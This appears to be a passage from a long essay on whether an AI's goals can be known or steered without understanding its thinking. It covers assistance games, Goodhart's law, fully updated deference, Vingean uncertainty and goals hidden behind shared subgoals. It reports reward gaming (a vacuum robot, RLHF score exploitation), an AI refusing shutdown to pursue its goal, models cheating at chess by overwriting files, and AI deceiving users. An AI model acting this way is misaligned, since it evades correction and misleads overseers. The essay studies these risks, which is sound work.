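Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described this as a game with two players, a human and a robot. At the start, only the human observes θ, which determines how much she values each outcome. Each player then sees what the other does, and both receive the human's reward. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without either being told to. The researchers proved that the robot can play optimally knowing only the current state of the world and the probabilities it currently assigns to the possible values of θ.

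In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human makes two staples, and the robot concludes that θ is somewhere between 0 and 1/3, with every value equally likely. The robot does best by acting as if θ were 1/6, the average. Ninety staples are then worth 90 × 5/6 = 75, compared with 50 for fifty of each and 15 for ninety paperclips.

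A human who knows how the robot learns will sometimes choose what looks like the wrong action. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one item of each kind is worth only 1. But if she made two staples, the robot would make 90 more, worth 45.9. If she made one of each, it would make 50 of each, worth 50, so she gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, the robot learned better, on every measure, from demonstrations designed to teach than from efficient ones. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later showed how to solve these games with exponentially less computation and relaxed the assumption that the human acts rationally.

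The robot can do without understanding partly because somebody else knows θ, much as Putnam could use "beech" because other people can recognise beeches. But real people may not know θ, or θ may not exist. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that inverse reinforcement learning and related methods assume that a reward or utility function describes human preferences well. The blogger Scott Alexander questions this assumption in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He had rewritten his article several times that day while cursing the keyboard, and he asks whether an observer should conclude that he likes writing and deleting articles. Somebody has to decide in advance how a robot should interpret such behaviour, and a bad decision could teach it the wrong goal.

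### Compressed pointers

Abram Demski discusses this kind of specification in *The Pointers Problem*, a follow-up to John Wentworth's essay of the same name. Nobody can write down everything that people value. A compressed pointer would be a small amount of information that leads a system to learn the rest appropriately. The system could aim to cooperate with people while knowing very little about them, and its goal might be much simpler than theirs.

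Stuart Russell, who helped develop the cooperative game, answered the objection that this only replaces the problem of specifying human values with the problem of specifying how to learn them. In an exchange that Alexander published, he argued that nobody can work out the square root of a trillion-digit number in their head, but someone who writes down an algorithm for square roots and proves it correct has made real progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-standing critic of such proposals, agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, but denied that anyone knew a rule that would work.

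A person may also do better by following somebody else's judgement than her own. Demski imagines a psychiatrist who has won a Nobel prize for a theory of depression that led to better treatments. Someone who wants to reduce depression might trust this psychiatrist's estimate of how depressed a patient is more than her own. She doesn't need to understand the theory, but she does need good reason to think that the estimates track the truth. Requiring only that they match her own estimates would be a mistake, because the psychiatrist could meet that requirement by fooling her. Demski suggests that AI systems should similarly pursue people's values using whatever models people believe track the things they care about.

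### Goals that nobody can yet compute

A description may point to an answer that nobody has yet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "indirect normativity" covers proposals that use such descriptions to specify an AI system's values indirectly. *Indirect normativity* gives the example of specifying them by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions.

Yudkowsky's version is coherent extrapolated volition, which Demski summarises as what people would think if they were somewhat smarter, knew somewhat more and had grown up longer together. Yudkowsky considered the goal the easiest part of the problem to explain. He compared it to explaining why one wants to fly to London, as opposed to how a Boeing 747 works.

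Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define such a goal precisely. His definition begins with a mathematical description of a particular human brain and places it in a hypothetical environment with a computer of unlimited power. The hypothetical person can think for centuries, create colleagues, and use the computer to simulate the AI and the world it acts in. Eventually she outputs a number, U, which can depend on what the AI does because she can simulate it. The AI's goal is to make U as high as possible. The AI doesn't have to run the whole process, because it can reason about what U would probably be.

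*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define and extremely hard to compute. One can still know a great deal about such a number. By the prime number theorem, about one in every 9 × 10²⁹ whole numbers below that bound is prime, although nobody will ever count them. *Formalizing value extrapolation*, an online discussion of the proposal, quotes a similar argument that a system maximising U "cannot understand the exact form of U" but can have well-founded beliefs about it, such as that torturing people would lower U.

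A participant in the discussion objected that a formula can determine U without giving the system any practical way to learn about it. Suppose the formula contained only a cryptographic hash of the brain data, a short code from which nobody could feasibly recover the original, and an instruction to search for data that matched the code. U would be the same number. People who knew where the code came from could still predict that torture would lower U, but a system with only the formula could not. Christiano answered such worries by saying that the system could use people's models of one another or ask them. The objector wondered what the system could ask, since nobody can define "torture" formally.

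The objection is convincing for a system that starts with only the formula. A system that had also learned that the code came from a human brain, and what human beings are like, could reason as people do. The two systems differ in the evidence they have. Evidence mattered in the same way for the healer, whose goal would have been just as definite without a test but much harder to achieve.

Christiano and others also discussed what the system would do before it had worked out what U favoured. One participant feared that it would gather resources at people's expense, since resources are useful for almost any goal, and discover only later that people mattered. Another thought that a system clever enough to take over the world for the sake of U could also work out that it should do so without destroying anything. Christiano said that, as far as he knew, his proposal was the first precisely specified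 goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI.

### Steering by a measurement

An agent that cannot recognise a property directly has to steer by some measurement of it, such as a test result, a demonstration or a person's approval. The main objection to steering without understanding is that the agent may score well on the measurement but achieve little of the property. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a vacuum-cleaning robot that receives a reward each time it cleans up dirt. It earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.

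This is an example of Goodhart's law, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern phrased as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* distinguishes four ways it can happen:

- In the regressional case, choosing the options with the highest measurements also favours those with lucky errors.
- In the extremal case, very high or low measurements come from unusual conditions in which the measurement no longer works, as with an old Geiger counter in a treatment beam.
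- In the causal case, changing the measurement leaves the property as it was. Cooling a thermometer does not cure a fever.
- In the adversarial case, somebody with other aims manipulates the measurement.

The regressional case is the easiest to calculate. Let V be an option's true value and X the error, so the measurement is V + X. Suppose that V and X are independent and that both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because they have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of any total m:

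E[V | V + X = m] = m/2

Here E[ ] means the expected value. An option that measures 6 is worth about 3 on average, and the other 3 is error. Options with higher measurements are still better on average. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that this isn't really Goodhart's law, because the statistical relationship between the measurement and the goal still holds.

The outcome is very different if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose V is still normal, but the probability density of a large error is inversely proportional to the square of its size. An option can measure 100 if V is 0 and the error is 100, or if V is 3 and the error is 97. An error near 97 is only about 6 percent more likely than one near 100, whereas a V near 3 is about 90 times less likely than one near 0. Almost every option that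 measures 100 is therefore an ordinary option with an enormous error. The expected true value of an option that measures 100 is about 0.02, compared with 50 when both distributions are normal.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this result. Suppose V and X are independent, V has a finite mean, X is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense, and V's tail is sufficiently lighter than X's. Then, as the threshold t rises,

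E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V]

As t rises without limit, choosing only options that measure above t becomes no better than choosing at random. But if the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the expected V grows without limit as t rises. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an earlier essay by Thomas and Kwa, concluded that, in practice, one should not optimise too hard when errors are heavy-tailed, but can go "full speed ahead" when they are light-tailed.

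Because value and error are assumed to be independent, the limit in the bad case is no gain rather than unlimited harm. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* contrasts this with earlier work on goals that compete for the same resources, where optimising for one harms the other. In those cases, steering by a measurement can leave an agent worse off than not steering at all.

Kwa and colleagues also studied a common safeguard in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, developers train one model to predict people's judgements, then train a language model to produce text that the first model scores highly. The safeguard is a penalty on the language model for departing too far from its original behaviour. If the scores are heavy-tailed, this penalty does not guarantee good results. The language model can raise its average score without limit by very occasionally producing text with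 an enormous score, while its overall behaviour barely changes and its true value does not improve.

### Replies to the measurement objection

Large errors can be rare. Kwa and colleagues examined two scoring models. In their more realistic test, they used one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores were roughly normal, which suggests that the errors were light-tailed too. Developers can also prevent the heavy-tailed failure by capping the score.

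Besides light tails, the good result requires errors that are independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably are not. Suppose V is normal, and the measurement is exact when V is outside the range from −1 to 1 but has normal errors with standard deviation 2 inside it. These errors are light-tailed and average zero, but very high measurements almost always come from ordinary options with large errors, and the expected V settles near 1 no matter how high the threshold is.

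Another reply is that an agent with a de dicto goal need not treat the measurement as its goal. The vacuum-cleaning robot had no reason to care whether the floor was clean. A robot that wanted a clean floor, and treated the number of cleanings only as evidence, would know that dumping dirt made that number worthless as evidence. Such an agent can also correct for errors it knows about. If the errors are normal with variance σ², an option that measures m has an expected value of m/(1 + σ²). An option that measures 6 with error variance 1 is therefore better than one that measures 8 with error variance 3, since their expected values are 3 and 2.

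This is a good reply if the agent's assumptions about its errors are accurate. It also requires that developers can give a system such a goal. In the exchange with Russell, Yudkowsky said that one could train a system to make a webcam image look a certain way, but nobody knew how to direct it toward the actual paperclips beyond the webcam.

People who understand a property often have to rely on measurements too. A doctor who understands a disease still orders blood tests. Her understanding helps her notice when a result makes no sense, so it reduces her exposure to Goodhart's law without removing it.

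An agent may also have a reason to influence the evidence it learns from. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong 2015) examines this problem for agents that are still learning their values. The healer gains nothing by rigging her test, because a rigged result would not tell her which mineral works. But if θ is whatever people will want next year, an agent can make its task easier by changing what they want. Demski considers having the agent serve a person's current values, so that it gains nothing by changing them later. The agent's goal would then shift whenever her values did. If developers instead fixed the goal when they switched the agent on, it might resist her after she changed her mind.

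### Fully updated deference

An agent that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them stop it, which is much of the appeal of Russell's approach. Suppose a doctor knows which mineral works and a robot does not. If the robot gives mineral A immediately, the expected value is still 4. It could instead announce that it is about to give A and let the doctor switch it off. The doctor lets it continue with probability 0.6, which is worth 10, and otherwise the robot does nothing, which is worth 0. The expected value is then 6, so the robot prefers to let the doctor decide.

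Yudkowsky and MIRI object that this reason to ask permission disappears once the robot has learned enough, which they call the problem of fully updated deference. A robot that has run the perfect test knows which mineral to give, so the doctor's permission adds nothing. If the robot thinks the doctor would mistakenly veto one correct proposal in ten, asking lowers the expected value from 10 to 9, so it would rather not ask.

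Even if some uncertainty remains, the robot has no reason to defer once it can gain no further evidence worth gathering. It can then only average over the remaining possibilities, as the robot in the paperclip game did when it acted as if θ were 1/6, and it behaves exactly like an agent with a fixed goal. If it can foresee reaching this point, it also has a reason to avoid being switched off beforehand.

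In Alexander's example, an AI thinks it equally likely that humans want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, but rules them out when a horrified programmer reaches for the off switch. If it guesses between the other two theories, it can expect half of the maximum value. Allowing the shutdown looks better than guessing if humans, left to themselves, would achieve more than half by the AI's standards. But the AI can do better still by refusing to shut down, finding out which theory is right and acting on it. In Alexander's comic version, the AI asks the humans their favourite colour, and when they say red, it kills them all and fills the universe with red paperclips.

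Russell replied that this could happen only if the designers had given zero probability to everything except a few kinds of office supplies. He argued that an AI should start with a broad range of possible goals and never become certain of a wrong one. While important questions remained open, it would act cautiously, ask permission and observe more. He also saw no problem in an AI that refused to shut down merely to keep observing. If this was guaranteed to be harmless, nobody had reason to object; otherwise, the AI had reason to ask permission for that too.

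Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, which may happen long before it is certain. A broad range of possible goals therefore helps only if it includes something close to the right one and the evidence favours that one over the others. Alexander concluded that the two men mainly disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of what humans want that no further evidence would correct.

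Russell added that a small error would be tolerable. If the AI's final goal gave people 99.9 percent of what the right goal would have given them, they would probably still be far better off than if they had relied on their own efforts. This is plausible, but it assumes an almost ideal outcome, and Goodhart's law gives a reason to doubt that a powerful agent maximising an almost correct goal would produce one. Yudkowsky expected that any learning rule people then knew how to state would lead to a goal whose pursuit destroyed everything they value. He also argued that even a perfect rule would produce an AI that people had no need to correct, rather than one that let them correct it.

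## The case that a goal can be known when the thinking behind it cannot

Alexander's story about the red paperclips does not explain how the AI manages to kill everyone. The ending still makes sense because the reader knows the AI's goal and how capable it is. Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty, which means being unsure what a more capable agent will do but fairly sure of the result. The name comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once proposed a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. His editor replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

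### Predicting the result without the moves

The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article from an online encyclopedia of Yudkowsky's ideas, points out that anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. To build a machine that played better than they did, Deep Blue's programmers had to give up the ability to predict its every move, but they still knew that it would try to win.

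In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argues that a weak chess player's belief that Kasparov is better than an ordinary grandmaster is about the final position, which she expects to be a win for Kasparov. She can hold this belief even though she would guess the same moves for both players. Yudkowsky compares this to being driven to the airport through a strange city. The passenger can predict where the car will end up without being able to predict a single turn. He needs to know only that the driver wants to get him there, plans competently and knows the city.

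### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

A forecast of a game's result need not come from forecasts of the moves. Arbital shows this with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and its opponent, who has no idea which it will choose, gives each a probability of 5 percent. Her forecasts are well calibrated, meaning that things she gives a 5 percent probability happen 5 percent of the time. RandomBlue picks each move at random, using the probabilities she would give Deep Blue's moves in the same position. Her forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players in any position, yet she expects to lose badly to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

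Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) contains an earlier version, in which a computer picks its moves from his guesses about what Kasparov would play. Yudkowsky plays only about two games of chess a year, but he is confident that he would beat the computer. It has only his chess knowledge and uses it badly, because it plays the move he thinks is best only some of the time, whereas he would always play it.

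A surprising move also means something different from each player. Suppose the observer knows a little chess. She thinks move A would give her opponent a 60 percent chance of winning and move B only 30 percent, so she considers B unlikely. If Deep Blue plays B, it must have rated B above every other move. It may have found a flaw in A, but it also preferred B to the remaining moves, so B is probably much stronger than she thought. She should now expect the game to go worse for her. If RandomBlue plays B, the random draw is no evidence that B is good. She still thinks B is a poor move, and her prospects have improved.

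This pattern is possible only because the observer has limited computing power. Any complete game is a sequence of moves m₁, m₂, m₃ and so on, and its probability is a product:

P(game) = P(m₁) × P(m₂ | m₁) × P(m₃ | m₁, m₂) × …

If she gives both players the same probabilities on every turn, and plays the same way against each, then any given complete game is as likely against one as against the other. Her opponent must therefore be equally likely to win in both cases. Strictly speaking, her beliefs are inconsistent, but she can hold them because nobody can add up the probabilities of all the winning games in chess. With unlimited computing power, she would see which moves win, expect Deep Blue to play them, and no longer give the two players the same forecast.

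An observer can know something about Deep Blue that forecasts of its individual moves leave out, as a combination lock illustrates. Someone who doesn't know the combination might give each digit a probability of 10 percent, whether a locksmith or a child is turning the dials. He still expects only the locksmith to open the lock, because her choices match the combination. In chess, the equivalent of the combination is which moves are good. This follows from the rules, so an observer who knows them lacks only the computing power to work it out.

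Kasparov may have mistaken a random move by Deep Blue for a deliberate one. According to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, one of the machine's designers said a bug in the first game of the 1997 match stopped it from selecting a move it had analysed, so it made a random one. Kasparov took the move for deep strategy. He won that game, but the experience supposedly shook him so badly that he played too cautiously afterwards. Andy Boyd of the University of Houston thinks nobody will ever fully understand how it affected him. If the story is right, Kasparov's conclusion would have been correct for a player who always has a reason for its moves, but Deep Blue had no reason for this one.

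Even a very strong player can have gaps in its ability. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a position in which White has extra pieces but cannot use them, while Black can keep moving the king indefinitely. A person soon sees that the game is a draw. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, evaluates the position as winning for White until its search reaches the draw under the rule that ends a game after 50 moves without progress. An observer who relied on Stockfish's general strength would predict the wrong result. In a simple game such as noughts and crosses, Vingean uncertainty does not arise, because people already know the best moves.

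### The intentional stance

Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) gives an earlier, philosophical version of this argument, also using chess computers. It distinguishes three ways of predicting a system's behavior. In the physical stance, we apply the laws of nature to the system's physical state. In the design stance, we assume that each part will do its job, as when a typist expects a bell near the end of the line. In the intentional stance, we attribute goals and information to the system and work out what it would be rational for it to do. Even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope was to treat the machine like an intelligent human player.

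Dennett was mainly concerned with predicting a machine's moves, and he called such predictions "very precarious". They can fail if the observer is wrong about the machine's goals or information, if several moves are equally good, or if the machine is better than the observer at finding the best move. This last problem gets worse as machines improve. Yudkowsky also assumes that the machine is rational, but he predicts the result instead of the moves, and a prediction that the machine will win becomes more reliable as the machine gets stronger.

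Dennett thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the computer really has beliefs and desires, since the answer doesn't change the predictions. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares take a similar view in *Resources for Chapter 3*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. When they write that an AI "wants" something, they mean that it reliably steers toward certain outcomes and adapts when it meets obstacles, whether or not it has any feelings.

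Demski treats knowing a mind's goals without knowing its thinking as part of what it is to see it as an agent. In his essay on Vingean agency, Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows and perhaps more, and he expects her actions to serve her goals at least as well as the best plan he can think of. He can't predict what she will do, so he can narrow down his expectations only by asking what would be good or bad for her goals. He hardly needs a separate account of her beliefs. If he knows that she wants cheese and she turns left, he can conclude that there is probably cheese on the left.

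Agency in this sense depends on the observer. If Bob learns enough to calculate Alice's every step, she no longer has Vingean agency for Bob, although she has not changed. Demski says that ants have little of it for him because he knows how they find the food in his house, though he usually just expects them to find it without thinking about how. He worries that the standard theorems about rational choice miss this side of agency. They derive beliefs and preferences that fit a complete list of an agent's decisions, including ones it will never face, so someone who already had the list would have nothing left to predict.

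Whether a system counts as a Vingean agent depends on the observer's ability, so the concept is an awkward basis for deciding which systems have goals. It is less awkward as an account of how a limited observer can know anything about a stronger mind, because that observer doesn't have to settle whether Alice would still count as an agent to somebody cleverer.

### A machine of unknown purpose

In all these examples the observer knows the goal. Yudkowsky's *Recognizing Intelligence* (2008) considers what an observer could infer without knowing it. An explorer lands on an alien planet and finds a metal machine. Its superconducting cables carry large currents without resistance, and dozens of its gears mesh perfectly. She has no idea what the machine is for, yet she concludes that something intelligent designed it.

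She can do this because she recognises solutions to smaller problems. Hard metal keeps its shape, which helps with any task that takes a long time. Gears carry force from one place to another, and most shapes chosen at random would jam or fly apart. Problems like these come up with many different goals, so she can see that the machine solves them well without knowing which goal it serves. For the same reason, she can learn little about the final goal from the solutions.

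She has to assume that the aliens' goals have some order. If she saw them make cheesecakes in many places over many years, she would infer that they like cheesecake. But if their goals changed at random from moment to moment, she could not tell a machine from a heap of dust, because any arrangement of matter would be as likely as any other to be their work.

Readers of the essay objected that this resembles William Paley's argument that living things must have a designer, as a watch does. Natural selection has also produced gears and electrical conductors, without any intelligence. So good design is evidence of some process that selects for results, which need not be a mind. Another reader observed that a bomb is supposed to fly apart, so nobody can call a machine well made without guessing what its parts are meant to do. The explorer makes such a guess about the gears, though not about the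 machine as a whole.

### Judging how much somebody knows

To predict that the driver will reach the airport, the passenger must judge that she knows the city, although he does not know what she knows about it. *I can tell you know a lot, although I'm not sure what* (Aboody, Davis and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can make such judgements. Participants saw which actions an agent chose and rated how much the agent knew. The researchers made sure that the actions always fitted several possibilities, so participants could not tell exactly what the agent knew.

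They compared the answers with a computer model based on the assumption that people expect others to choose actions for the value of the information gained. In a made-up quiz show, for example, one of eight boxes contains a prize worth 8, and the host will reveal which box for a fee of 5. If a contestant has narrowed the choice to n equally likely boxes, guessing is worth 8/n on average, and paying is worth 8 − 5 = 3. Guessing is better only if n is 1 or 2. If she refuses the host's offer, the audience can infer that she has ruled out at least six boxes, but not which ones.

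The model reproduced fine-grained patterns in participants' judgements, so people seem able to estimate how much someone knows as well as to notice that she knows something. A later paper, *People can infer the magnitude of other people's knowledge*, added a second experiment in which participants also judged how much the agent believed she could still learn. The model again matched their answers.

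These results support one part of the case, that an observer can assess a mind's competence without knowing what it is thinking. They do not show that people can work out an unknown goal, and the inference itself depends on knowing roughly what the other person is trying to do. If the contestant did not care about the prize, an observer could not infer anything about what she knew from her refusal to pay.

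### A goal that nobody wrote

Chess is a favourable case because people wrote the goal into the machine. Deep Blue's programmers knew it would try to win because they had written the rule it used to compare positions, and they understood how its search used that rule. They understood a good deal, even if they did not understand particular moves. Yudkowsky himself says in *Belief in Intelligence* that he can predict the result of Kasparov's games because he knows and understands Kasparov's goals.

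An observer who can't inspect the program would have to infer its goal from results. Arbital suggests that if the consequences of an agent's past actions have a short description, one might guess that this description is its goal and expect similar consequences in future. After a program has won a hundred chess games, "it tries to win" is a very good guess. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* argues that a program that wins however its opponent moves is in effect steering the board toward checkmate, as though checkmate were an internal goal.

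However, one cannot tell from the games alone how far such a goal extends. A conventional chess program does nothing to stop an opponent who overturns the board, because its goal concerns only the positions it represents. Fortune (2025) reported that when Palisade Research told several AI models to win against Stockfish, some cheated, for instance by overwriting the game's files. Both kinds of system could be described as "trying to win", but that description supports very different predictions about each when there is a way to win without playing better chess.

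The models in Palisade's test acquired their goals through training, which rewards results but does not write a goal into the system. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* that such systems are likely to end up with the wrong goals. They compare this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but it gave them desires for other things, such as hot meals and attractive mates, and their descendants eventually invented birth control.

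The analogy also weakens Dennett's claim that an observer on a distant planet could work out what its inhabitants want by assuming that natural selection had fitted them to survive and reproduce. An observer who assumed that prehistoric humans had the single goal of having descendants would have predicted much of human behaviour correctly for a very long time, but would not have predicted that people would later use contraception.

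For a trained AI, the corresponding assumption is that it wants whatever its training rewarded. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* lists several alternatives for a fictional AI called Agent-3. It might want a high score for its own sake, something that accompanied high scores in training but does not in new settings, or things that are useful for many purposes, such as knowledge and power.

Vingean reasoning still applies to such a system, but its conclusion is conditional on the system's goal. Suppose an observer is 90 percent sure that an AI has the goal its developers intended, and thinks that otherwise it has one particular unwanted goal. The AI achieves whichever goal it has with probability c, and if it fails, neither outcome occurs. The intended outcome then has probability 0.9c and the unwanted one 0.1c. If c rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the probability of the intended outcome rises from 45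 percent to about 89 percent, and that of the unwanted one from 5 percent to about 10 percent. Greater ability alone can never make the observer more than 90 percent sure of the intended outcome.

Uncertainty about the goal also makes surprises harder to interpret. When Deep Blue made an unexpected move, its opponent could usually assume that it had found a better way to win. An unexpected action by a trained system might equally be the first sign that it is pursuing a different goal. A passenger who knows that his friend is driving him to the airport will assume an unfamiliar turn is a shortcut, but if he has only guessed the destination from earlier trips, he has to consider that she may be going somewhere else.

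## The case that goals cannot be known or directed without understanding

A passenger guessing where his friend is driving can rely on the many things they share, including a language and a rough idea of why people go places. An observer might share much less with an advanced AI system. Several writers conclude that nobody could know or direct such a system's goals without understanding how it thinks, but some of their arguments support this better than others.

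### Decisions too complex to explain

The most sweeping claim comes from the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019), who argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that certain decisions of a superintelligent AI have no explanation that is both 100 percent accurate and comprehensible. He calls this unexplainability. He uses a related term, incomprehensibility, to mean that no human can completely understand any fully accurate explanation of certain decisions.

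In one of his examples, which resembles Lucie's mortgage application, an AI weighs a hundred facts about each applicant. A report of every fact and its weight would be accurate but useless to the applicant. If the AI named only the two most important facts, the applicant could easily follow the explanation, but it would be inaccurate because the other 98 also affected the decision.

Yampolskiy supports the claim with mathematics. He treats an explanation as a compressed version of the system and its data. There are 2^N strings of N binary digits but only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. The argument is correct, but it shows only that some strings can't be compressed, and an AI's decisions may not be among them. He also matches decisions with mathematical conjectures and explanations with proofs, then appeals to Gödel's result that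 some true statements have no proof. He admits that this matching need not preserve what the decisions are about.

His informal argument is more persuasive. People can hold about seven items in short-term memory, and a machine might hold a trillion, so some accurate explanations would probably be too long or intricate for any person to understand.

Yet an observer can know what a decision is for without following the explanation. Yampolskiy mentions a chess program that explains a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. If the opponent had three legal replies at every turn, the full proof would contain 3¹¹ = 177,147 lines of play. People who could not keep all of them in mind would still know that the program gave up its queen to win. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) argues for a similar limit on human understanding, using the example of an AlphaGo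 move that experts at first took for a mistake. It grants that people can check whether such a system succeeded without understanding how.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, goes further by arguing that people cannot fully control advanced AI. His standard is high because he thinks partial safety isn't enough when humanity's survival is at stake. He would need another premise to get from incomprehensible decisions to a conclusion about goals. His 2019 paper quotes the researcher Bill Hibbard, who says that because we cannot comprehend such AIs' thoughts, we won't be able to sort out the effects of conflicts between their interests and ours. But Deep Blue's opponents knew it was trying to beat them at chess, even though they could not follow its thinking.

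Yampolskiy raises the more relevant worry that an AI could deceive its users, giving each one a false explanation that someone of their abilities would believe. People used to accepting its answers without explanation would not notice when it began to manipulate them. An observer therefore cannot rely on the AI's own account of its goals.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) discusses whether an inability to understand an AI might itself be useful information for safety decisions. It also covers the claim, from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that people could not contain a superintelligent AI because it would understand them better than they understood it. This would be alarming even if everyone knew the AI's goal, just as knowing that Deep Blue's goal is to win at chess doesn't help anyone beat it.

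### A mind that keeps acquiring concepts

tsvibt (the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen) offers an argument that is directly about goals. It concerns a mind on a "voyage of novelty", which means a creative search that keeps bringing in ideas and ways of thinking that people have not seen before. In *The voyage of novelty*, he notes that this is why people want advanced AI in the first place. They hope it will understand things that they do not.

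Such a mind outgrows an observer's partial model of it, because each part of the mind works in a context that the other parts supply. If a programmer rewrites one function, any code that calls it may behave differently, even though that code is unchanged. Similarly, an agent that keeps its goal but adopts a new method of making decisions may act very differently. tsvibt compares the mind to Neurath's ship, which its sailors have to rebuild while keeping it afloat.

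People often understand one another by what he calls gemini modelling, which means using a twin of the other person's thought in one's own mind. A woman who sees a man shuffling along with his eyes shut and his arms held out knows why, because she would do the same. This works only if the twin's context is similar to that of the original thought. When unfamiliar concepts surround it, even a familiar thought may have effects the observer doesn't expect.

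An observer who does not understand a mind's ideas may not notice when it develops a new way of thinking. Someone who doesn't know set theory can overhear set theorists discussing "HOD mice" and tell that they are reasoning, but not whether the reasoning is valid. If a powerful new way of thinking first appeared in their set theory, she would miss it. Even useful knowledge of what a mind can do may become outdated. A customer may know that her plumber can fix a shutoff valve but can't soundproof her room, without knowing how to do either job herself. If the plumber kept learning, she could not predict what he would be able to do next. The problem also grows over time, because ideas the observer does not understand help produce further ideas.

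tsvibt makes an important concession. If an observer could rightly understand an agent as fundamentally wanting X and nothing else, the mind would be comprehendible indirectly, as Deep Blue and Kasparov are, because it would put every new idea to use in pursuing X. What he doubts is that anyone could know the premise, that the agent wants X and only X, when the mind is still growing in this way.

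He sees several obstacles to knowing a mind's goals. A mind's values may not be separable from its understanding, at least until it has settled on pursuing a fixed kind of world, partly because, as De Blanc points out, a goal may not survive a change of ontology. Whatever makes a mind's goal govern its actions is also part of the mind. Any process within the mind that favoured a different result could get it by altering that part, so an observer who was right about the goal might later be wrong.

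The problem is worse if the mind has to work for a long time without correction, because people must then know its goal, and know that the goal will last, before it starts. Finally, tsvibt thinks that existing concepts of values and agency do not explain what determines the direction of a mind's effects on the world. To prove that a system wanted only X, someone would first have to define what it means for a system to want something.

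These reasons for doubt do not prove that the knowledge is impossible. Learning often leaves a person's goals unchanged. A doctor who learns that germs cause disease still wants her patients to live, and she pursues this by means she could not have imagined before. But people also change their minds about what matters as they learn, and tsvibt's argument requires only that an observer cannot tell in advance which will happen.

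tsvibt (2022), in *Are there cognitive realms?*, considers a more radical possibility, which he calls "especially speculative". Minds in different realms could each think about anything, but they would differ in their entire way of thinking, perhaps even in whether they had beliefs or concepts. He suggests that minds might have to specialise, much as half of one strong deck in the card game Magic: The Gathering combined with half of another would probably make a worse deck. On the other hand, the same limits on knowledge and computation apply to every mind and may push them all toward similar forms. A reviewer of the essay thought it plausible that any learning algorithm people could devise would be at most as expressive as the human brain's, so that only one realm would matter in practice.

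### Final goals behind shared subgoals

An observer who cannot inspect a mind's goal directly may also be unable to infer it from what the mind does and thinks. *Ultimate ends may be easily hidable behind convergent subgoals* (tsvibt, 2022) gives the example of a farmer who turns the earth, sows seed, pulls up weeds, sprays for pests and puts up a fence. Each action makes it more certain that he is trying to grow crops, but none reveals whether he will eat or sell them.

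Bayes' rule explains why more observation may not help. Evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more probable under one than the other. Suppose an observer thinks a farmer is equally likely to be planning to eat his crops or to sell them. If the farmer would put up a fence with probability 0.9 under either plan, the fence leaves the odds at 1 to 1, and so would a hundred more observations like it. If he then plants a thousand rows of rhubarb, which he would do with probability 0.05 if he meant to sell his crops and 0.0005 if he meant to eat them, the odds become 100 to 1 in favour of selling.

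The version of a subgoal that somebody pursues can therefore be a clue to their other goals. A traveller who buys a few hundred dollars' worth of local currency is probably planning small local purchases, and a person who stores gold at home may be worried that ordinary money will collapse. This clue disappears when the versions are easy to exchange for one another. A medieval farmer could not heat his house with an ox or grind wheat with sunlight, so a neighbour who saw him collecting firewood learned something about his plans. Someone who sees a modern household buying electricity learns much less. Since exchangeable resources are useful for many purposes, agents with different goals have a reason to make resources more exchangeable, as people have done with energy, money and computing power.

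Convergent instrumental subgoals are those that agents with many different final goals would pursue, such as acquiring resources. Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* compares an AI that gathers resources to make paperclips with one that wants to hoard resources for their own sake. Both have to work out how to get resources, and putting paperclips at the end of a long chain of subgoals should add little to the planning, so someone watching the two AIs plan would see much the same thing from each.

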